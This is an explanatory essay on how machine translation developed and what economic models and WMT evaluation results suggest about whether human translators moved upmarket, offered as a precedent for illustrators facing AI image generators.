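# Machine translation, human translators and what their history suggests about AI image tools

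## How machine translation developed, and the claim about human translators

Machine translation is translation by software. Researchers first demonstrated it in public in 1954, and for the next four decades it was mostly a tool for armies, governments and large companies. Now anyone with a phone can use it for free. *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) reports that more than a billion people ask Google for help with a translation each month.

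Professional translators have competed with machine translation for longer than most office workers have competed with AI, so people who write about AI and jobs often use them as a precedent. They usually argue that free software gave translation to people who would never have hired a translator, and that professionals lost the low-paid work but kept a living in legal, medical and certified documents, where mistakes have serious consequences and someone has to answer for them. On this account, illustrators and designers can expect much the same from image generators, the AI systems that make pictures from a written description or other pictures.

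### From hand-written rules to language models

Early machine translation systems applied bilingual dictionaries and grammar rules, both written by linguists, to each sentence. Hutchins, in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (2014), describes a decade of optimism after the 1954 demonstration, which ended in 1966 when a US government committee, ALPAC, concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation. American research nearly stopped for over a decade. The systems that survived had narrow uses. The US Air Force installed one called Systran in 1970, the European Commission followed in 1976, and a Canadian system, Météo, translated weather forecasts from English into French. Organisations with large amounts of text could now get rough drafts quickly. From the late 1980s, a growing number of ordinary people bought cheap translation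 programs for personal computers. The online service CompuServe offered automatic translation from 1994, and in 1997 the search engine AltaVista opened Babelfish, the first free web service, built on Systran. Hutchins (2001), in *Machine Translation and Human Translation*, called much of the output of such services garbled, and took their growing audience as proof of a "huge latent demand".

Google Translate opened in 2006 as a statistical system. In *Statistical machine translation live*, Och (2006) explained that his team fed the computer billions of words, including plain text in the target language and human translations aligned with their originals. The software used these to work out which phrases tend to correspond. Och said that it worked better on news than on novels and advised against trying poetry. By 2012, it offered free translation of web pages, text in phone photos, YouTube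 captions and spoken conversation (Och, 2012).

Statistical systems of this kind cut a sentence into words and phrases and translated the pieces largely independently, so the results were often disjointed. In 2016 Google began to replace them with a neural network that takes in the whole sentence. Le and Schuster (2016) described its two stages in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*. The first converts the source sentence into a series of number lists, each representing everything read up to that word. The second writes the translation one word at a time, giving most weight to the source words most relevant to the next one. Bilingual raters compared the two systems on sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, and found 55 to 85 percent fewer errors on several major language pairs. Google ran these tests itself, on fairly ordinary prose, and Le and Schuster added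 that the network still dropped words, mangled names and translated each sentence without using the rest of the paragraph. Users noticed how fluent the translations were, but Moorkens and Guerberof Arenas point out in *Artificial intelligence, automation and the language industry* that a mistranslation is harder to spot when the sentence around it reads well.

Large language models reached the public with ChatGPT in late 2022. Neural translation systems learn mainly from texts paired with their translations, while language models learn from enormous amounts of text, most of it in one language at a time, and can translate as one of many tasks. Users can therefore tell a language model who the reader is, supply background or ask for another version. Google has since put its Gemini models into Translate, which now translates idioms such as "stealing my thunder" by meaning instead of word for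 word. OpenAI launched a free rival in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI quietly launches ChatGPT Translate with support for 25 languages* (2026), and TechSpot noted that users can pick a tone for business, academic or child readers.

Research teams compete each year at the Conference on Machine Translation, and the titles of its annual findings reflect the change. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) lists several, including "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet" from 2023 and "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets" from 2025. For the 2026 contest, Wu, Troshin and colleagues had a language model write and refine several candidate translations of each passage (*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, 2026). Language models then compared the candidates in pairs, and the team submitted the one with the most wins.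 They used this method to enter all 23 translation directions.

### Who does what in the translation market

Translators work with written text and interpreters with speech, but official statistics often count them as one occupation. The combined total can rise because hospital and court interpreting is growing, even while written translation shrinks.

Written translation has several levels, and machines have affected each differently. The lowest is gist use, in which someone reads a raw machine translation only to learn roughly what a text says. Professional translators had little of this work to lose. Hutchins noted in 2001 that before the software existed, secretaries and clerks with some knowledge of the language did it in a hurry, if anyone did it at all.

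At the next level, a company publishes raw output with a cursory check or none. Moorkens and Guerberof Arenas date this practice to the neural systems, and give online reviews and tweets as typical cases, since these are short-lived and can do little damage. The level above is post-editing, in which a person is paid to check and correct a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. Maintenance manuals for heavy machinery are a standard example, since they have to be clear and free of serious errors but nobody reads them for the style. Full human translation covers texts such as EU legislation, documents for medical devices and literary fiction. Even there, the translator usually has software, above all a translation memory, which stores earlier translations for reuse.

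Certified translation is more a legal category than a level of quality. A named person or firm declares in writing that the translation is complete and accurate, as courts and immigration offices often require. The buyer pays for the translation and for someone to take responsibility for it.

Nobody knows exactly how large each layer is. Moorkens and Guerberof Arenas cite industry research from 2019 that put post-editing at roughly 4 percent of turnover, but they warn against trusting such figures. Machine suggestions now appear in the same programs as translation memories, and a freelancer may use them without telling the client, so some of what firms sell as human translation began as machine output. More recent Chinese figures are much higher. 樊 (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, a report for the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, quotes an industry survey in which companies delivered nearly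 30 percent of translation tasks by technology alone and about 40 percent through post-editing. The two sources differ in country, year and unit (turnover in one, tasks in the other), so they do not show a trend, but they do suggest that machine drafts are now a normal part of paid work.

### The account as three claims

The account contains three claims, and each could be true without the others.

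1. Access: casual users gained translation that they would otherwise have gone without.
2. Upmarket shift: machines took the low end, meaning work that clients buy mainly on price and where an error costs them little. Professionals moved to high-stakes work, where an error can cause legal, medical, financial or reputational harm and a person must verify the result.
3. Image parallel: illustrators, designers and photographers will follow the same course as image generators improve.

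Hutchins made an early and very hopeful version of this claim in 2001. He expected crude online translations to teach the public the value of professional translation and so raise demand for it, and he wrote that the profession would be "busier than ever".

Timothy B. Lee's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* (2023) is the clearest statement of the upmarket claim from ChatGPT's first year. Lee, a journalist, gave two reasons why AI had not put many translators out of work. One was that people still did better in fields such as law and medicine, where mistakes are so expensive that clients will pay extra to avoid them. His main example was Barbara Leon, a freelancer in Spain who translates contracts, divorce agreements and immigration records. She told him that ChatGPT would translate "trust" as *confianza*, which means trust in a person. The legal arrangement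 called a trust has 20 or 30 possible Spanish translations, and choosing among them takes knowledge of American law, Spanish law and the document itself. Some of her translations also go to courts or agencies that require an expert's sign-off.

These two protections may not last equally well. Leon's example depends on seeing a single word without its context. A language model given the entire contract has much of the context she describes, so translators' advantage here shrinks as the software improves. A rule that a qualified person must sign protects translators however good the software gets, until someone changes it.

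Lee's other reason was post-editing. Arle Lommel, an analyst at the market research firm CSA, told him that it cost about 60 percent as much as ordinary human translation, and that many clients used the saving to have more text translated. Translators earned less per word but could handle more words in an hour.

Lee was already reporting bad news about pay. A British translator, Mark Hemming, told him that rates had barely moved in 10 or 12 years and that well-paid work had become harder to find. Lee also cited official figures showing that median pay fell by 8 percent after inflation between 2010 and 2021. He compared translators to taxi drivers, whose knowledge of the streets lost its value once phones could give directions. He was predicting deskilling, in which software makes a job easier, so less skilled people can do it for less money. Specialising did not make everyone feel safe. One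 translator who answered a CSA survey still earned decent money from finance, technology and agriculture, but was setting up an unrelated business to leave translation. Lee shows convincingly that some work was protected, but he does not follow anyone who moved into it from other work.

Later versions of the claim follow the same outline. The head of the language app Duolingo told the NPR reporter Greg Rosalsky that people translate every button in the app, because a mistake there is unacceptable, while machines draft much of the course material for people to check (Michigan Public, *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs for translators?*, 2024). The economist Daron Acemoglu told Rosalsky that he nevertheless expected most translators' incomes to suffer. Gray (2026), in *AI Takes the Easy Translation Jobs*, reported that certified work was holding up, based on data from Protranslate,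 a company that sells translation. In Finland, *Mihin kääntäjiä ja tulkkeja enää tarvitaan tekoälyn aikakaudella?* (roughly, "What do we still need translators and interpreters for in the age of AI?") collected 14 responses from public language services, translators, scholars and professional associations, and concluded that human translators remain indispensable. Most of these people know the work well, and most also have a stake in whether human translators are still needed.

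Lee's article also applies the translators' story to other occupations. He hoped it would calm readers who feared for their own professions, since it suggested that automation takes decades and leaves time to adapt. People in the image trades often cite photography instead. Hohnstadt, in *Is AI Killing Illustration?*, recalls that photography terrified painters and then pushed art towards Impressionism, Cubism and graphic design, but he concedes that "almost nobody makes a living painting portraits anymore". Art prospered while portrait painters largely lost their trade, so it is unclear who has to do well before a profession can be said to have adapted.

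### What "moving upmarket" can mean

The same question applies to translators. The claim that they moved upmarket may mean that high-stakes work is now a larger share of the work that remains, that individual translators changed what they do, or that the amount of high-stakes work grew. People switch between these meanings, but evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. A country has 100 translation jobs, 60 low-end and 40 high-stakes. Machines eliminate 50 of the low-end jobs and do not affect the rest.

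| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Low-end jobs | 60 | 10 |
| High-stakes jobs | 40 | 40 |
| All jobs | 100 | 50 |
| High-stakes share | 40% | 80% |

The high-stakes share has doubled only because half the translators have lost their jobs. The same 40 people hold the same 40 high-stakes jobs, and there is no more high-stakes work than before. If machines had taken 55 low-end jobs instead of 50, the share would have reached 89 percent, so heavier losses make the remaining translators look more upmarket.

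The table could also hide real movement. Suppose that 15 of the high-stakes translators retire and 15 people who lost low-end jobs take their places. Every figure stays the same, yet 15 people have done what the account describes, and 35 others have not. Only data that follow the same translators over several years could distinguish these two situations.

If high-stakes jobs instead rose from 40 to 90, there would be enough new jobs for all 50 displaced translators. Even then, those jobs might go to newcomers, such as bilingual lawyers, and the low-end translators might still be out of work.

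Average pay figures need the same care. A reader who commented on Lee's article pointed out that adding many jobs at below-median wages lowers the median even if no existing translator earns less. The median also rises when the worst-paid jobs disappear, even if nobody gets a raise.

The published versions of the upmarket claim do not all mean the same thing. Hutchins was predicting growth. Peng Tianyang, the dean of a translation school in Beijing whom 樊 quotes, is describing movement when he says that more and more translators are turning to specialised fields, but his figures cover how companies deliver work, not individual careers. Protranslate's data come from one seller's business. They can show that customers still order certified translations, but not whether the people who fill those orders used to do other work.

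## What economic theory predicts when machines take the easier work

The upmarket claim assumes that when machines take the easier work, the harder work that remains keeps or gains value. Two economic models are relevant, one about how many tasks people still do and the other about how much skill those tasks need.

### How automation changes the demand for workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks that firms assign to people or machines. For a translation, the list might include reading the source text, looking up terms, writing a draft, comparing it with the original, asking the client about an ambiguous clause and fixing the layout. When a machine takes over a task, workers lose it (the displacement effect). The product also becomes cheaper to make, so firms sell more of it and need more people for the tasks that machines cannot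 do (the productivity effect). Some technologies also create new tasks for people (the reinstatement effect). Post-editing is arguably one such task.

Total pay in an industry equals the value the industry adds multiplied by the share of that value that goes to workers. In the simplest version of the model, workers' share equals the share of tasks they do. Suppose people do 80 percent of the tasks in translation and software cuts this to 50 percent. Total pay then falls unless the value the industry adds grows by at least 60 percent (0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6).

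Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that automation is most likely to hurt workers when the machine is only slightly better than the people it replaces and those people were cheap to hire. The firm saves little, so it has little to pass on to customers, but the workers still lose the task. *AI and jobs*, a review of this literature by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), calls this "so-so automation". Parts of the translation market may fit, because replacing the lowest-earning translators saves a client very little. *The Status of the Translation Profession in the European Union* (Pym, Grin and colleagues, 2012) found that most translators earned from under €6,000 to about €50,000 a year, and that about 60 percent worked part-time.

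Casual machine translation displaces almost no translators, but it also gives them no extra work unless some casual users later pay for a human translator, as Hutchins hoped in 2001.

### Whether the remaining work needs more skill or less

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) ask which tasks the machine removes. Their model mainly assumes that workers can do any task at or below their own level of expertise but none above it, and that anyone who takes a job must do every task in it that machines do not. People who cannot do the hardest remaining task are therefore shut out of the job.

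If machines take a job's easier tasks, workers spend more of their time on the hard ones. Fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. If machines take the hardest tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls.

*Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson's plain-language essay on the same research, illustrates this with two kinds of American clerk. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, leaving them the problem-solving. Inventory clerks kept the counting and stocking but lost the tracking and pricing calculations that had once required training.

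| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured expertise by how rare and specialised the words in each task description were, and found that wages rose by 18 percent when an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation.

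If translators are like accounting clerks, which is the favourable case, the remaining jobs pay better but there are fewer of them, and translators who do not qualify have to leave. If they are like inventory clerks, translation comes to require less skill, and more people do it for less money.

The two predictions rest on different views of drafting. People who expect an upmarket shift see much of it as routine, particularly in manuals and other repetitive texts. Once software does it, translators can spend their time on ambiguous clauses and on terms with no exact equivalent. People who expect deskilling say that drafting is the skill translators spend years learning. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of working translators, describes how, in post-editing, clients treat the machine's text as mostly complete and leave the translator "fixing" it. A column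 in the Financial Times, *How AI has de-skilled translation*, contrasts this with software development, where AI agents write the code and developers spend more time on judgement and coordination. Many translation agencies, however, stopped paying people to translate subtitles from scratch and offered them post-editing instead.

Both views could be right about different translators. Autor and Thompson note that proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but a skilled task for an editorial assistant. Similarly, drafting may be the lesser part of the job for a contract translator who knows two legal systems but most of the skill for a subtitler, so the same software could help the first and hurt the second.

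Whether machine translation lowers the skill barrier also depends on what buyers want checked. To find a mistranslation in a fluent sentence, the checker has to understand the source text about as well as a translator would. A client who wants that check still needs a translator, while one who only wants the text to read smoothly can hire anyone who writes well in the target language. Regulation can also keep the barrier in place. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that where the law requires a licence, AI changes the number of qualified people only indirectly, for example by helping candidates study for the exam.

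The effect can also change direction over time. Autor and Thompson give the example of Amazon's warehouses, where software first took most of the thinking out of the job. Robots may now take over the physical work and leave fewer, more technical, better-paid jobs. Translation may be moving in the opposite direction. Earlier software was most useful on repetitive text, but language models can now use context to choose between specialised terms, one of the skills that were supposed to protect legal translators.

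### How much more translation people would have to buy

Both models depend on how buyers respond to lower prices. Autor and Thompson assume a strong response. They concede in a footnote that accounting clerks may have lost jobs for a simpler reason: the clerks' productivity rose until customers had all the bookkeeping they wanted.

Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose a machine draft doubles a translator's speed and cuts the price by 40 percent. Each page now takes half the time, so total human hours hold steady only if clients buy twice as many pages. If the elasticity, *e*, is the same at every price, a cut to 60 percent of the old price multiplies the volume by 0.6^(−*e*). Setting this equal to 2 gives

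*e* = ln 2 ÷ (−ln 0.6) ≈ 0.693 ÷ 0.511 ≈ 1.36.

The table shows what happens at other elasticities, with the old level as 100.

| Elasticity | Pages bought | Human hours | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 129 | 65 | 77 |
| 1 | 167 | 83 | 100 |
| 1.36 | 200 | 100 | 120 |
| 2 | 278 | 139 | 167 |

An elasticity of 1 describes a client with a fixed translation budget who spends the whole saving on more text. The analyst Arle Lommel told Lee that many clients did this. Translators' hours would still fall by 17 percent.

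A translator's earnings depend on the price of the work as well as the hours it takes. If the price falls to 60 percent of its old level and the translator receives all of it, working twice as fast raises hourly earnings by 20 percent. Working only 30 percent faster lowers them by 22 percent, and the translator needs a 67 percent gain in speed to break even. Experiments can measure the real gain, but agencies have to set their rates before they know how a given job will go. Palmer (2026) explains in *Beyond words*, an article based on research with translation companies, that they base post-editing rates on expected speed. When the machine's draft is poor, the translator has to work extra time unpaid or deliver worse work.

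Elasticity probably varies a great deal between kinds of text. An online shop that pays less per product description might translate its entire catalogue instead of only its bestsellers. An immigrant who needs a birth certificate translated will not buy a second translation just because the price has dropped. If this is typical of certified work, steady demand protects it in a downturn, but faster translation will reduce the hours it provides.

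Demand can also grow for reasons other than price, such as trade and migration. With an elasticity of 0.5, demand growth of 5 percent a year would restore the lost hours in about nine years if the software got no faster. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) reports that US translator employment declined in areas where more people used Google Translate, so demand there evidently did not grow enough to replace the lost work.

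### When a human check is worth its price

The argument that high-stakes work is safe relies on a comparison that buyers make, at least roughly. Paying someone to check a machine translation makes sense when

(chance of a serious error) × (share of errors the check catches) × (loss from an error) > price of the check.

Suppose a machine makes a serious error in 10 percent of documents, and a translator charges $100 to check a document and catches 80 percent of these errors. The check is worth buying if an error would cost more than $1,250. If the machine improves and makes serious errors in only 1 percent of documents, that threshold rises to $12,500.

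| | Chance of error | Errors caught | Price of check | Loss must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker machine | 10% | 80% | $100 | $1,250 |
| Better machine | 1% | 80% | $100 | $12,500 |
| Better machine, cheaper check | 1% | 80% | $20 | $2,500 |
| Better machine, errors harder to spot | 1% | 40% | $100 | $25,000 |

The last row matters because people easily miss fluent mistranslations. As software improves, the remaining errors may be the ones people are worst at finding, which would make a human check even less valuable.

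A client with 1,000 documents might have 300 in which an error would cost more than $1,250, and 50 in which it would cost more than $12,500. If a better machine raises the threshold for checking from the first figure to the second, the number of documents worth checking falls from 300 to 50. The client would then need six times as many documents of the same kind to keep the checkers as busy. Better machines therefore shrink the high-stakes work to which translators might retreat, unless the volume of text grows or a rule requires the check.

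Clients may be paying for someone to take the blame as well as for the errors caught. If the translator compensates the client in full for any error that slips through, the check is worth the chance of an error times the entire loss. The two thresholds become $1,000 and $10,000, so responsibility makes the check a little more valuable, but as the machine improves, that value falls just as fast as it would without that responsibility. Cautious clients would pay more than this to avoid a rare disaster, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back.

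The calculation also assumes that the buyer bears the loss and knows the error rate. A hospital that skips a check on a consent form saves $100, but the patient may suffer most of the harm. The hospital will therefore buy too few checks, which is one economic argument for a legal duty to use a human. A buyer who thinks the machine makes serious errors in 1 percent of documents, when the true rate is 10 percent, will wrongly skip the check whenever an error would cause a loss between $1,250 and $12,500. Buyers who cannot read the translation are unlikely to notice that their estimate is wrong.

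### Why buyers need signs of quality

For these people, translation is a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) trace the term to a 1973 paper by Michael Darby and Edi Karni. The seller usually knows better than the customer what the customer needs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish the risk that the seller provides more than the customer needs from the risk that the seller provides less. An agency could sell full human translation for a text that needed only post-editing, or charge for human work and deliver a raw machine draft.

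Clients know about the first risk and may suspect it even when the advice is honest. Translation companies told Palmer that when they recommend a better service, clients often think the companies just want to make more money. Clients who cannot see the difference between two services choose the cheaper one.

George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market explains how buyers' inability to judge quality can drive out good sellers. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons") offer a price based on average quality. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so those owners withdraw, and both the average quality and the price fall. Chan's *Why are most translators underpaid?* (2005) used the same reasoning to explain translators' low pay.

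Pym, Grin and colleagues simulated such a market with invented numbers. Buyers expect a quality of 0.85 and pay 42 per unit of work. At that price, skilled and unskilled translators deliver an average quality of only 0.76, so buyers reduce their offer to 40, and the price keeps falling until it settles at 38. Skilled translators deliver better work than buyers are paying for. They would earn 44 if buyers could identify them, so the lack of a reliable signal costs them 6 per unit.

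Certification is meant to provide that signal. It can apply to the translator, who passes an exam or meets some other standard, or to the document, as in certified translation. Both help a buyer who cannot read the text, unless they are too easy to obtain. In 2011, Pym, Grin and colleagues found an organisation that offered the title of Certified Translation Professional for $227 per language pair, with an online exam that may not have tested language skills properly. Their simulation includes the extreme case in which signals cost money but are so common that buyers ignore them all. Skilled translators then need a higher price to cover the expense, but the market price falls to 27 and only unskilled translators stay.

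Free machine translation makes the problem worse, since anyone can now produce something that looks like a translation. Pym, Orrego-Carmona and Torres-Simón (2016), in *Status and technology in the professionalisation of translators*, describe scammers who steal real translators' CVs, take on work in their names and deliver unedited machine output. They also studied ProZ.com, a website where translators bid for jobs. Bidding at first pushed prices down and drove trustworthy translators away, so the company introduced identity checks and, in 2009, its own certification scheme.

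The evidence on whether certification raises translators' pay is mixed. Pym, Grin and colleagues found that members of the French translators' association earned more than non-members, although better translators may be more likely to join. Chan (2010), in *Perceived benefits of translator certification to stakeholders in the translation profession*, surveyed people who hire translators for translation companies. They considered certification a fairly reliable signal that made hiring easier, but the gain in pay might be minimal. Australia has perhaps the most developed certification system in the world, but a study by Pym and colleagues found that up to a third of its translators and interpreters say they are likely to leave the sector, citing pressures that certification cannot remove, including low pay and uncertified people taking over the work. Some respondents to a survey described by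 AUSIT, the Australian professional association, also complained of faked credentials.

Palmer thinks a market for lemons is a real danger today, with cheap post-editing pushing out translation tailored to the client. But falling prices do not prove that this is happening. Some clients used to pay for more quality than they needed and have now stopped, which is bad for translators but not a market failure. AI may also make it easier for buyers to judge a translation, and so make translation less of a credence good. A buyer can paste a finished translation into a free tool and read it back in their own language, which would reveal a missing paragraph or a reversed meaning, though probably not a badly chosen legal term.

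### Where the next experts would come from

The idea that human translators will move upmarket depends on a supply of experts, and most experts started as beginners. Simple, low-paid jobs produce translations and train the people who do them. When software does those jobs, clients save money and have no reason to care about the lost training.

In many occupations, an employer could pay for the training instead. Economists have long noted that firms hesitate to do this because a trained worker can leave for a competitor. Most translators also have no employer to train them, since about 74 percent of translators in Europe were freelancers when Pym, Grin and colleagues studied the market.

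The damage would take a long time to show. Imagine a country with 900 expert translators who each work for 30 years, so that 30 retire every year. Training takes five years, and half of the beginners give up at the end. To replace the experts who retire, the country needs 60 new beginners a year, and so 300 beginner jobs. If software reduces those jobs to 100, only 20 people can start each year and 10 become experts. The number of experts then falls by 20 a year at first. Ten years after the smaller groups begin to finish training, 700 experts are still working and clients may see nothing wrong. The number eventually settles at 300.

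Some of this may already be happening. Palmer writes that many new translators start their careers doing only post-editing, which gives them little chance to develop their own judgement. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) mentions claims of a talent shortage in subtitling, where poorly paid post-editing is common, but calls the reports of translators leaving anecdotal. Outside translation, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite research in which American companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds by 13 percent. A Danish study found effects of less than 1 percent.

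A shortage of experts is not inevitable. A shortage would raise experts' pay, which would encourage more people to pay for their own training and might attract bilingual lawyers or nurses. Universities could teach more of what beginners used to learn at work. Demand for experts might also fall as fast as the supply, since better machines leave fewer documents worth checking. In that case the country in the example would not need the 600 missing experts, but there would also be little or no shift upmarket.

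### What the models leave out

Most of these models compare the economy before a new technology with the economy after everyone has adjusted, and leave out the transition. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this a serious gap, because displaced workers may spend months unemployed, lack the skills for available jobs or have to accept lower pay. Autor and Thompson add that the people whose expertise loses value are usually not the ones who benefit from new expertise; displaced factory workers, for example, rarely became programmers.

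The cost of retraining could decide whether translators move into specialised work. Someone who earns €30,000 a year and gives up work for two years to study law loses €60,000, before any fees. If legal translation pays €5,000 a year more, it takes 12 years to recover the lost income. This might make sense at 30 but makes little sense at 58. The software also keeps improving, so documents that needed a human check at the start of the course may no longer need one at the end.

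The models also assume competitive markets, in which nobody has the power to set pay. Many translators work through agencies or online platforms, and *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* describes platforms that impose post-editing on translators without negotiation. An agency or platform with that power can keep much of the saving from faster work, so translators' pay may fall even if the work needs as much skill as before.

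International competition can also lower translators' pay. *Moving up the value chain?* applies to the translation market a theorem that trade tends to equalise wages between countries. Clients can send work over the internet to places where translators charge less, which would push down rates in richer countries even without machine translation. A fall in translators' pay therefore does not by itself show that machines caused it.

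## Experiments comparing machine and human translation quality

Whether a human check is worth its price depends on how often the software makes serious errors and whether a person would make fewer. The largest body of evidence comes from the yearly contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which also includes human translations.

### How judges score a translation

For the 2025 contest, the organisers paid agencies to translate the test texts and entered the results as one more system, so judges scored them without knowing which translations were human. For most language pairs, a judge read the source text beside a translation, highlighted each error, labelled it minor or major, and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that scores should be more reliable when judges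 have just marked the errors.

For two language pairs, the organisers used a related method called MQM, in which professional translators also name the type of each error. A formula turns the number and severity of errors into a score. One common set of weights deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major error and 10 for a critical one, so a passage with two minor errors and one major error loses 7 points.

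Software can score translations much more cheaply than human judges can, but developers can train their systems specifically to score well. In 2025, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in automatic scoring for all but one language pair. Human judges ranked it considerably lower, possibly because its developers had used similar automatic scores in training.

### From the first claims of parity to the latest rankings

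In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Bilingual judges had scored each sentence without seeing the rest of the article. Two groups replied within months. Läubli and colleagues found that professional translators comparing the same translations preferred the human version when they read whole documents. Judges who see only one sentence can't notice, for example, that it calls a company by a different name from the sentence before it. Toral and colleagues pointed out that some of the Chinese sentences were themselves translations from English, which made them easier for the machine. When professional translators judged only translations of text first written in Chinese, they also rated the human version higher.

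Machines have caught up with human translators even though WMT has since adopted most of what these critics wanted. In 2025, its judges saw passages in the context of whole documents, the source texts were all originals rather than translations, and many of the judges were professional translators.

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, re-examined the WMT campaigns of 2022 to 2024 that used MQM. The human translation came first in five of the six language pairs they studied from 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three from 2024. In 2024 it came second for Japanese to Chinese and eighth for English to Spanish, while two human translations from English to German came sixth and ninth out of 19.

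Judges also found at least one error in 19 to 87 percent of the human-translated passages, depending on the language pair. These shares don't reliably predict how the human translation ranked. In 2022, the human translation from English to Chinese had errors in 86 percent of passages and still ranked first. In 2024, the human translation from English to Spanish had errors in 19 percent and ranked eighth. Part of the difference comes from the judging, since each 2022 Chinese passage was annotated three times, which gave judges more chances to find an error. The competing systems had also become much better by 2024.

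The 2025 contest included human translations for 15 language pairs. They finished first or in a statistical tie for first in six pairs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat them in ten.

| Language pair (2025) | Human | Best machine | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Professionals |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Professionals |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | Professionals |
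| Japanese to Chinese* | −3.5 | −4.4 | Professionals |
| English to Korean* | −1.9 | −2.5 | Professionals |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | Professionals |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | Others |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | Others |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | Others |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | Others |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | Others |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | Others |
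| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | Others |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | Others |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | Others |

\* MQM scores, where 0 means no errors. "Professionals" are translators or linguists; "others" are researchers, students and bilingual crowd workers.

The human translation reached the top group in five of the six language pairs that professionals judged, but in only one of the other nine. This roughly matches what the critics of 2018 would have predicted, and it suggests that less experienced judges undervalue human work. The judges' experience can't fully explain the difference, though. Icelandic and Estonian have few speakers, so machines have less text to learn from, and different agencies produced the human translations. Professionals also did the MQM judging in 2024, when human translators did not come first in any of Kim and colleagues' three pairs.

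Kocmi and colleagues include a check on one of the nine, in which a machine translation researcher with experience as a translator reassessed 40 documents in Serbian. The researcher thought the official judges might have underrated the human translation, but still rated Gemini clearly higher.

The scores are also noisy. When several people judged the same English to Chinese passages, the correlation between their scores was only 0.23, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For Maasai, the judges rated even the human translation as close to worthless, so the machine's narrow win there is meaningless.

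In a change from earlier contests, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to post-edit machine drafts and left many language pairs with no human translation, though some texts still had one written from scratch. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, recalculated the rankings of 44 systems from the scores that the organisers released, and human translation from scratch came first.

Post-edited translation ranked eighth, behind six of the competing systems, when every passage counted equally, and second when every document did. Judges saw each spoken document as a single passage, while a software document could have up to 37 passages, so counting documents equally gives much more weight to speech, where machines are weakest.

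This result is better for human translators than the one for 2024, but less evidence supports it. Only six of the 16 language pairs had any human translation, and three of those were English to Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese, where human translators had also won in 2025. Judges also scored different systems on different texts.

Kanojia and colleagues make a fairer comparison between human translations and a set of machine translations of the same passages, which they assembled from several models' output. The human translators were 14 points ahead on spoken documents, for which many systems relied on a flawed automatic transcript. On software text, the machine translations were as good as human ones written from scratch, and on news they matched the post-edited ones. This machine set came thirteenth in the overall ranking, so the best systems would probably have done better.

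*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that its automatic scorer ranked the same human work very differently. Post-edited translations had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while those written from scratch were in the middle of the table at 13.3. The scorer may give post-edited text higher marks because it has been revised, or because it started out as machine output. A client who uses such a tool to choose a supplier could mark down the work that human judges liked best.

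### What the human translations are

The human translations in these tests are commissioned and vary in quality. In 2025 a different sponsor paid for each language pair and used its own agency. Tom Kocmi, who helps to organise the contest, told the trade publication Slator's podcast that the translators struggle with fatigue and time pressure and were not allowed to work by editing machine output. He considers claims that machines have matched human translators unreliable.

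Kocmi and colleagues add in a footnote that the contest's translations do not necessarily get the checking that sworn or literary translations do. This seriously limits what the rankings can show about an upmarket shift, because they compare machines only with ordinary paid translation. A specialist with time and a second reader might well beat both entries. The comparison is still the right one for the many clients who buy ordinary paid translation.

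The texts have a similar limit. The organisers chose news, social media posts, videos, fiction and school exercises partly because people without specialist knowledge could judge them, and they did not include contracts or drug leaflets.

Within those subjects, though, the contest is harder for machines than everyday use. For news, speech and social media, the organisers chose the texts that software predicted would translate worst. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much this matters. It reports that even an early version of a translation model being trained at the AI company Cohere made no major error in more than 90 percent of the training documents, according to an automatic judge.

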